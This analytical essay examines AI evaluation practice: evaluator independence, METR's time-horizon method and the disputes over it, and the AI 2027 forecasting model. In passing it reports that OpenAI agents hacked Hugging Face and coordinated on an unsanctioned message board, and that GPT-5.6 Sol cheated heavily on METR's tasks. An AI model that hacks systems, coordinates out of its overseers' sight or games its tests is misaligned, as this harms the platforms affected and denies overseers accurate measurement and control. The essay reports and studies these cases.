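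Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's members meet the standard of meaningful independence. He points to shared donors and to staff who have moved between the industry and the evaluators, such as the head of Guidelight, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators, who may not get the next model if they publish a harsh report.

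Future access is the hardest problem to solve, because it remains even if no money changes hands and everyone discloses their ties. However, Bak-Coleman concludes that these evaluations are "clearly captured", when the ties he lists show only that evaluators have a motive to be lenient, not that they have been.

Evaluators also have incentives in the other direction. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming findings about new abilities do well in the media and on social media, which pushes evaluators towards dramatic tests. The two biases may not cancel out. Evaluators with different funders could check whether results depend on who is paying by running the same test on the same model, but they rarely can, because tasks are private and access lasts only a few days.

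### Evidence or a verdict

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR, is writing about loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human direction and people can't stop them. She thinks much of the talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. An auditor who declares a company's safeguards adequate is therefore giving an opinion on an open scientific problem.

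Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence:

- Companies could learn from one another. Competitors find it hard to share details privately, for legal and social reasons, and public reports rarely contain enough for another company to try a method itself.
- Scientists outside the companies could join the discussion about standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain less than company employees from moving fast.
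- Readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, a company can choose a friendly one and few people will notice.

The last benefit makes an evaluator's lack of independence less of a problem, because readers who distrust its funding can test its reasoning. They would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie about what it saw. Cotra accepts this, but she doesn't want readers to have to depend on its judgement as well.

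Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* similarly argues that companies themselves should publish a compilation of all the relevant evidence about risk rather than an argument that the model is safe. A company that has to argue for safety has little reason to include unfavorable results.

Her case is weaker for biological weapons, where the evidence may help an attacker, so the public may have to accept a panel's verdict on the most sensitive material without seeing it. A panel that lists its caveats would still be more useful than one that says only "adequate", and evaluators could publish the number of tasks, the margin of error and the hours of elicitation without revealing much.

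Cotra took part in an extensive outside investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026 and coordinated the attack on an unsanctioned message board. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the agents' behaviour. METR (2026) explains that they had planned to stay for two days. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together and noted that it was incomplete, the company invited them back twice and provided a fuller set of transcripts. The report states that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

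The investigators published an appendix on their methods, but Cotra acknowledges that they "did not share our prompts (and certainly not our code)". She says transparency will never be perfect because of limited capacity and the need to protect companies' intellectual property. She still believes that a careful reader's interpretation of the report is "about as good as mine".

That may be true of the evidence in the report, but a reader can't check how the investigators selected it. If they used an AI model to sort the transcripts, for instance, its prompt served as the marking rule, and a different prompt might have led to a higher or lower count of a given behaviour. Outsiders would need the transcripts and code to reproduce the counts, and OpenAI's models to replicate the investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*,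 METR now says that investigators of such incidents need complete transcripts or environments, and the ability to run the models and reproduce the behaviour.

The prompts and code would be useful even without OpenAI's transcripts. Another company could use them to look for the same behaviour in its own agents' records, which is the kind of learning between competitors that Cotra wants.

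## METR's time horizon as a test of open analysis

METR has been much more open about the measure it is best known for, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR publishes the results of individual runs and its analysis code, so outsiders can redo the calculation, change it and dispute METR's answer, as several have. These disputes matter because forecasters, including the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, have projected the trend years ahead.

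### How METR calculates a horizon

Version 1.1 of the test, from January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Most come from the HCAST collection, 66 are very short software tasks, and five are AI-research tasks from the RE-Bench set.

To find out how long a task takes people, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours (√(2 × 8)). When nobody has completed a task, a METR researcher estimates its length.

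The model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to these results. The curve gives the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a success rate of 80 per cent, β(log h − log t) has to equal log 4, which gives

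80 per cent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80 per cent horizon is 71 minutes. With the same h and a β of 1, it would be three hours. The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve as h, so it is not an independent measurement.

METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Large families of similar tasks could dominate the fit, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR gets the confidence interval by bootstrapping over families, tasks and attempts. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against their release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time.

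### What outsiders can and can't get

Outsiders can reproduce METR's horizons from the published files, though the whole pipeline takes about 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the confidence intervals. They can't fully replicate the horizons, because only 34 of the 228 tasks (15 per cent) are public. The files label each human time as measured or estimated, but Jonas Moss points out in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that they contain only one time per task, not the individual times behind each average.

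METR came close to replicating its own results when it introduced version 1.1, which had more tasks and a new harness. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. On the old tasks, the new harness changed the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 270 and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164, both well within the confidence intervals. The revised tasks probably had a larger effect. In the complete update, GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

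### A mistake in the fit

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its analysis. When searching for the likeliest values of h and β, the code had applied a penalty that grew with β², a technique called regularisation, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so most of its data lie to the left of the point where its curve falls to 50 per cent. A flatter curve through those data reaches 50 per cent later and gives a longer horizon. The correction cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed earlier models' horizons less.

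Anyone with the run results can check the size of this correction by fitting the curves with and without the penalty. METR also published a note on what else might be wrong with its analysis.

One problem is that models occasionally fail very easy tasks. If a model has a horizon of 12 hours and β is 1, the formula gives it a 0.14 per cent chance of failing a task that takes a human one minute. If β is 0.6, the chance is 1.9 per cent, so a few such failures push the fit towards a lower β and a flatter curve. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's record to show a pass on every task under 15 minutes. Although the changed record is strictly better than the real one, the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

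The table shows what other choices do to Opus 4.6's horizon. The value for a common slope is worked back from METR's noise-adjusted figure.

| Analysis | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | about 9 h |
| One slope, β, for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjustment for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
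| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

METR compared about a dozen curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and checking how well each curve predicted the results on that family. The curve with one slope for all models predicted best, which is a good reason to take that curve's lower estimate for Opus 4.6 seriously. METR's headline estimate, however, uses a separate slope for each model.

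The drop on private tasks could be a sign of contamination. Almost all of it comes from excluding RE-Bench, whose tasks are all public. On the four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 had not mastered, its success rates were 0, 25, 25 and 50 per cent, and Opus 4.6's were 100, 100, 86 and 100. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can change a horizon estimate. Outsiders can repeat the calculation but can't inspect Anthropic's training data to check for contamination.

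The human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have times that are too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the times in simulations, measured how the horizon changed, and projected the pattern back to zero noise. The result suggests that removing the noise would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent. The method is rough, since doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

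METR says that these analyses generally stay within its confidence intervals, but this offers limited reassurance because the intervals can be wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the suite were too difficult for the model, so the upper limit was poorly constrained. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the suite "nearly saturated". In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

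### A model that cheats

The choice of grading rule can matter more than any of these statistical choices. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with its usual harness. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR normally counts it as failure. R&D World gives the results under three rules:

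| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if it could have done the task honestly but found a shortcut. Counting it as success treats skill at exploiting a faulty test as skill at the task. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids both problems, but it removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which METR needed most. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

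An outsider can't tell from a file of passes and failures which attempts involved cheating. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. A second team would need the transcripts to check the reviewers' decisions. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post before publication, because METR had received sensitive information.

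### From a horizon to a date

The doubling time in METR's January figures is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A forecaster might start from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in early February 2026 and ask when a model will reach a work month, which METR counts as 167 hours. The horizon would have to grow by a factor of 167/12, or 13.9, which takes log₂(13.9) = 3.8 doublings.

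| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 745 days | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 |

The forecaster can move the date by more than a year by choosing which models to include. The long trend uses more data, but it is too slow if progress sped up in 2024. The short trend could capture that change, but it depends heavily on the recent horizons, which METR measures least well.

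All three rates predate the March correction, which lowered the horizons of recent models and so should lengthen the doubling times. The effect is probably small. On the new tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes, a difference of six doublings. If the correction cut Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20 per cent and left GPT-4o's unchanged, the difference would fall to 5.7 doublings, and the fastest doubling time would rise by about 6 per cent, from 89 days to 94.

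The starting value changes the forecast more. At 131 days per doubling, starting from the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, it takes 652 days to reach a work month. Starting from the top, 66 hours, it takes 175 days, and starting from the private-task figure of 7 hours 11 minutes, it takes 595 days.

METR has since added longer, more open-ended tasks. It published new results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A work month is 2.1 doublings from 40 hours, so at that rate models would reach it in about April 2027, counting from Astra's release in September.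 This date falls between the two earlier ones in the table, but a horizon from the new suite isn't strictly comparable with one from version 1.1.

### Four curves through the same data

These calculations assume that horizons double at a constant rate. Moss tested that assumption with METR's published data from version 1.1. He replaced METR's separate steps with a single Bayesian model based on item response theory, which examiners use to put students on a common scale when exam questions differ in difficulty. The AI models take the place of the students, and the tasks take the place of the questions:

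P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the AI model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task. Each task also deviates randomly from that average, so two four-hour tasks can differ in difficulty, whereas METR's curve gives a model the same chance of success on both.

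Moss then made ability depend on release date, using four different growth curves. The table gives the mean date at which each one reaches a 50 per cent horizon of a month and of 125 years, with 95 per cent credible intervals. (The AI Futures Project has used 125 years as a threshold for automating coding.)

| Growth curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in ability, so the horizon grows exponentially | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
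| Quadratic, so growth speeds up | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law, which can speed up or slow down | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating, so ability levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

All four fit the past about equally well. Their scores for predicting data left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally well calibrated. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data barely changed the range of dates he had assumed at the start, so they contained almost no information about such a date.

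The linear curve has a doubling time of 4.3 months, about the same as METR's 131 days. Yet it reaches a one-month time horizon over a year later than the 131-day line in the earlier example. Moss's data stopped before Opus 4.6, which would explain some of the gap. If he counted a month as about 730 clock hours instead of 167 working hours, this would add another nine months.

METR favours a constant doubling time. Its original paper found that exponential growth fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also sees no sign that growth is slowing, as it would on a levelling-off curve. A METR researcher told Moss that data back to 2019 were available in another folder, and predicted that they would favour the linear curve and a power law that speeds up slightly. When Moss added the older models, the four scores moved even closer together, to within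 about 3 points. The longer record also had a bend that none of his smooth curves fitted well.

There is a gap of two and a half years between the dates when the linear and quadratic curves reach a time horizon of 125 years. This gap comes from the choice of curve, and the data aren't enough to show which curve is right, just as three scores weren't enough in the invented hacking forecast.

### The dispute over 80 per cent

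Moss also claimed that METR overstated its 80 per cent horizons by roughly a factor of ten. He distinguished the "typical" horizon from the "marginal" horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it would complete 80 per cent of tasks of that length picked at random.

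The definitions differ because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of success on an average task, 99.5 per cent on an easy one and 7 per cent on a hard one. If a third of the tasks are of each kind, it succeeds 62 per cent of the time. The hard tasks lower its average much more than the easy ones raise it, so it reaches 80 per cent overall only on much shorter tasks.

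Moss argued that the marginal horizon matters in practice and that METR was reporting something close to the typical one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80 per cent horizon was about 15 minutes. Moss got 21 minutes for the typical horizon and less than one minute for the marginal horizon.

The METR researcher replied that METR's figure was closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, so the variation in difficulty already flattens the curve. METR also couldn't have calculated the typical horizon, because it has no measure of average difficulty for a task's length. For the model the researcher took to be Opus 4.5, METR's published figure was 42 minutes, while Moss's two figures were about 110 minutes and 5 minutes.

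Moss conceded that he hadn't really checked METR's method and that his description of it as typical was wrong. He didn't accept that it was marginal either, since METR never explicitly averages over the variation in difficulty.

In the discussion, a statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal definition was the right one. He had used it in his own Bayesian model, but his 80 per cent horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss had treated errors in researchers' estimates of human times as real differences in difficulty, which would exaggerate the variation between tasks and shorten the marginal horizon. Moss found this plausible and added that, with only one human time per task in the public data, any estimate would depend mainly on the model's assumptions.

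The exchange worked well as review. Moss could test METR's conclusions without asking permission, and METR's staff could point to the step he had misunderstood. But his title still includes the claim that the 80 per cent horizons are "an order of magnitude off", so anyone who skips the comments will miss the concession. He also writes in his summary that the choice of definition moves forecasts by no more than about a year, but his table shows 20 months for the linear curve.

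### Few tasks and few people

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". He also considers the tasks contrived because software scores them, they involve no other people or AI agents, they rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR had listed these differences from real work in its own paper.

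One of that paper's main authors answered such criticisms in a METR note. METR built only as many tasks as it needed for a solid result, because writing tasks and timing people were very expensive. In its checks, random errors in the human times made little difference. Because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, even an error that grows with task length would barely affect the long-run doubling time.

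That reply is convincing for the long trend, but less so for recent years. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If METR's times for the longest tasks were twice as long as they should be, one doubling would be spurious, an error of about 8 per cent. But the horizon grew by only 2.4 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the leading models at the start and end of a period covering much of 2025, so one spurious doubling would account for about 40 per cent of the apparent progress.

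The longest tasks also have the weakest human data. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The note acknowledges this. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, had pointed out that a systematic error in those estimates could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025.

An outside check, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), supports the defence of the trend. It carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28 to 47 per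 cent.

This last adjustment has the opposite effect to METR's correction for noise, which lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent. If both are right, they may largely cancel out. Applying only the one that suits an argument would be a mistake.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether the time a task takes humans is an even scale of difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Moss had looked at the same relationship and judged a straight line adequate. If Fithian is right, some of the rapid growth in time horizons as models passed through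 that range reflects the scale rather than faster progress, and a single doubling time hides this.

### What the public files couldn't reveal

Outsiders could question every step of the analysis that followed the run results: the penalty, the shape of the success curve, the growth curve, and the treatment of the human times. But they could not check how METR produced those results and times. The files don't show whether a private task is broken, whether a pass was legitimate, or whether a researcher's guess of 16 hours should have been 8.

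They also can't show whether the measure is valid for real work, because every task in them is self-contained and marked by software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam instead uses data from inside AI companies to estimate that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He puts benchmark-based estimates at 33 and 41 times those lengths. However, the benchmark-based estimates are projections from a general index of AI ability, not METR measurements, and he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

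OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. By comparison, a model with a horizon of 40 hours and a slope like Opus 4.6's should pass about 83 per cent of three-hour tasks in METR's suite. Some of the gap is to be expected, because METR times people who are new to the problem, and someone who already knows the code would often be quicker. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. Still, a forecaster who treats METR's horizons as the length of job a company can hand over to AI will probably overestimate what the models can do.

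METR's November update moves towards work of this kind, and its results will be harder for outsiders to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A second team would need the designs and its own panel of raters to check the first finding, because different researchers might rate the designs more favourably.

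METR could fill some of the gaps in its older data with less work. ErnestScribbler has asked for records that would show whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, the people who did the easier tasks would have taken longer on the hardest ones than METR's data suggest, and horizons have been growing faster than METR's trend suggests.

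## Why simulations of AI progress disagree

Extending METR's trend by hand gives one date for each set of assumptions. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation for thousands of sets. The forecaster chooses a range for each uncertain input, and on each run the computer draws one value from each range and calculates a date. The forecaster then reports the spread of dates, usually as a median and an interval containing the middle 80 per cent.

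Suppose AI's time horizon is now 15 minutes, and the forecaster wants to know when it will be long enough to automate coding. On one run, the computer draws a doubling time of three months and a required horizon of one work year (2,000 hours), which takes 13 doublings, or 39 months. On the next, it draws seven months and ten work years, which takes 16.3 doublings, or 114 months. After 5,000 such runs, the median is fairly steady. Five million runs would make it steadier but wouldn't narrow the spread, which comes from the ranges the forecaster put in.

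Two simulations can give different dates because they use different equations, inputs or definitions of the event, or because the code doesn't do what the write-up describes. All four problems have affected the timelines model behind AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The model is a good case to study because the group has documented these problems in unusual detail.

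### Two methods for one date

In the scenario, an AI company has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system that can do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing budget.

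The first method projects METR's 80 per cent time horizon forward until it reaches the length required for a superhuman coder. The table gives the main inputs as medians, with 80 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes, with no range | The same |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 work years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 work months (16 hours to 2 years) |
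| Doubling time at the start | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | The same |
| Chance that doublings get faster, stay the same or get slower | 45, 45 and 10 per cent | 40, 50 and 10 per cent |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | The same |
| Lead of unreleased models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | The same |
| How much a superhuman coder speeds up work on algorithms | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) |

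The last input matters before the superhuman coder arrives, because weaker AI systems also help researchers. The simulation therefore measures progress in "2024 months", where one unit is the progress AI makes in a month at its 2024 pace. As AI tools improve, each calendar month contains more than one 2024 month of progress.

The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI reaches a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI-research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic take this to be roughly the best human's level. They list what such a system would still lack and estimate how many months each gap would take to close. Lifland's medians include 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without outside feedback, and 5.5 for gaps that nobody has thought of.

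Professional forecasters from FutureSearch also supplied inputs for the second method. The same equations gave a median date of 2027 with Jurkovic's inputs, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. FutureSearch allowed 11 months for large codebases and 18 months for working without feedback. An outsider can trace this disagreement to particular inputs, which is much easier than comparing three overall guesses.

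New data can change a simulation's forecast, just as a different forecaster's choice of inputs can. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an older simulation by Tom Davidson, which gave 2040 as the date for human-level AI when run with the inputs he chose. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected. With updated inputs, the same simulation gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

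### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 model. Much of it concerned the case in which doublings get faster. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that each doubling would then take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, n doublings take

D + 0.9D + 0.9²D + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹D = D(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10D. With D at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit within 45 months. Starting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029, even before the simulation adds any help from AI. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon H after t months, from a starting horizon H₀:

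H = H₀(1 − t/10D)^(−6.58)

The exponent is log 2 divided by log 0.9. When t reaches 10D, the bracket is zero and H is infinite, so the formula has no meaning beyond that date.

The April version used a fixed 10 per cent rather than a range. The next table shows how much the forecast depends on that number. It gives the time from a 15-minute horizon to each forecaster's median requirement, assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months and there is no speed-up from AI.

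| Each doubling takes | Months to 1.5 work months (Jurkovic) | Months to 10 work years (Lifland) | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent longer | 71 | 168 | Never |
| The same time | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5 per cent less | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 8 per cent less | 32 | 42 | 56 |
| 10 per cent less | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15 per cent less | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The two forecasters differ by a factor of 80 on how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. If the horizon's doubling time is constant, their forecast dates are 28 months apart. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the dates are 8 months apart. A forecaster who assumes this acceleration has therefore largely determined the date before choosing the required horizon.

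The starting horizon matters just as little. If AI could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds today, instead of 15 minutes, it would need about 36 more doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, these would delay Lifland's date by more than 13 years, but on the accelerating curve the delay would be 8 months. titotal took this as a sign that the curve was wrong.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* confirms the mathematics but rejects the conclusion. It argues that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. In the nanosecond example, the first doubling would take 16 years, and the superhuman coder would arrive about 160 years later than in the original forecast.

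This reply works for the thought experiment but not for measurement errors. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, the true horizon would be 7.5 minutes, but the measured doubling time would stay the same. The forecast would move by less than a month on the accelerating curve, compared with 4.5 months on the constant one, so the model is insensitive to this kind of error. The AI Futures Project itself says adding uncertainty about the starting horizon would make little difference.

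### Should the curve accelerate at all?

The AI Futures Project gives two arguments for acceleration, and neither depends much on METR's data. One is that an AI system better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if such a system ever exists, growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

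The other argument is that later doublings should be easier because of the skills they require. Going from a one-minute horizon to two minutes mostly requires specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 requires planning, breaking up a job, and noticing mistakes. Long tasks use these same skills over and over, so improving them should help with all long tasks at once.

Both arguments are about the far end of the curve. The first is compatible with growth that stays nearly exponential until shortly before the end, which the AI Futures Project calls conceivable. The AI Futures Project also accepts that an AI system far better than humans might have a very long but finite horizon, if its success rate kept falling slowly as tasks got longer. So even if the argument about infinity is right, it gives no particular reason to start the acceleration at 15 minutes or to set it at 10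 per cent.

Lifland tried to test the 10 per cent figure by estimating how hard different doublings are before calculating what his estimates implied. His comparison of the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the one before. His comparison of one to four weeks with one to four years implied 30 per cent. By his estimates, the curve therefore accelerates too strongly at short horizons relative to long ones. He couldn't find a better formula that was similarly simple, so he kept the old one with a median of 8 per cent.

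The two sides agree that past data can't settle which curve is right. The AI Futures Project says it likes titotal's demonstration that very different curves fit the same points, and Moss found the same with METR's later data. Titotal treats the lack of evidence as a reason to put less weight on the accelerating curve, while the AI Futures Project relies on its two arguments for that curve and now thinks its original weight of 45 per cent was too low.

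### When the code and the text differ

A rerun of the AI 2027 code would have reproduced its results and missed its most important error. The error was in the calculation of how much AI helps researchers on the way to a superhuman coder. With Lifland's inputs, AI multiplies the speed of work on algorithms by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the end. If s is the share of the way covered so far, the code calculated the multiplier in between as

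1.1^(1 − s) × 8.5^s

Lifland had meant to apply this formula to the extra speed alone, 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end, and then add 1:

1 + 0.1^(1 − s) × 7.5^s

Halfway to a superhuman coder, the simulation multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Because it treated algorithms as half of AI progress and computing power as the other half, overall progress at that point ran at about 2.0 times the 2024 pace instead of 1.4. Correcting the formula made the median date about nine months later.

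The write-up wasn't precise enough to show which formula was right, so comparing it with the code line by line might not have exposed the mistake. A "backcast" exposed it by running the simulation backwards from its starting date and comparing the results with what actually happened. In the critique's backcast, the multiplier fell below 1 for past years, as if earlier AI tools had made researchers slower than they would have been with no AI. The AI Futures Project accepted the correction and paid titotal $500.

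The AI Futures Project then backcast the corrected formula against six people's estimates of how much past models had helped. The fit was reasonable, but all six were either forecasters on the project or scholars working with it. The corrected accelerating curve also fits METR's older horizons much better than the original did. The project attributes this largely to luck, since nobody had checked the fit before publication. A backcast can't prove that a curve will hold in the future, especially with so few data points, but it is an easy way to find mistakes like this one.

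Other mismatches affected how readers understood the forecast. The AI 2027 website showed past models' horizons with a curve rising through them. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15 per cent easier, but the simulation used 10 per cent. The curve didn't come from the simulation; Lifland had drawn it as a rough simplification. Much later, the AI Futures Project found that the curve didn't match its caption either, because the code had applied the 15 per cent to doublings of the horizon's logarithm rather than of the horizon itself.

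Members of the team had compared new models with the hand-made curve and described the match as support for their prediction. The AI Futures Project replies that this understated its case, because the curve was higher in 2025 than the simulation's central path and the new models would have looked even better against the real forecast. That may be right, but a match with a hand-made curve doesn't test the simulation.

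The second method had a similar problem. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and concluded that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026. The simulation used dates that the forecasters chose themselves, informed by the fit, but a reader could easily assume that it used the fitted result. Lifland's 80 per cent interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. At first titotal wrote that the write-up omitted this input, but withdrew the claim when the AI Futures Project pointed to the table that contained it. The AI Futures Project has since clarified the text and dropped RE-Bench from its newer model, conceding that the section had little point.

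In the "exponential" case, the horizon doubles at a constant rate, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. AI speeds up that progress, so the horizon grows faster than exponentially in calendar time. A correction to the write-up now explains that the label applies before the simulation accounts for AI's help.

### Inputs chosen by judgement

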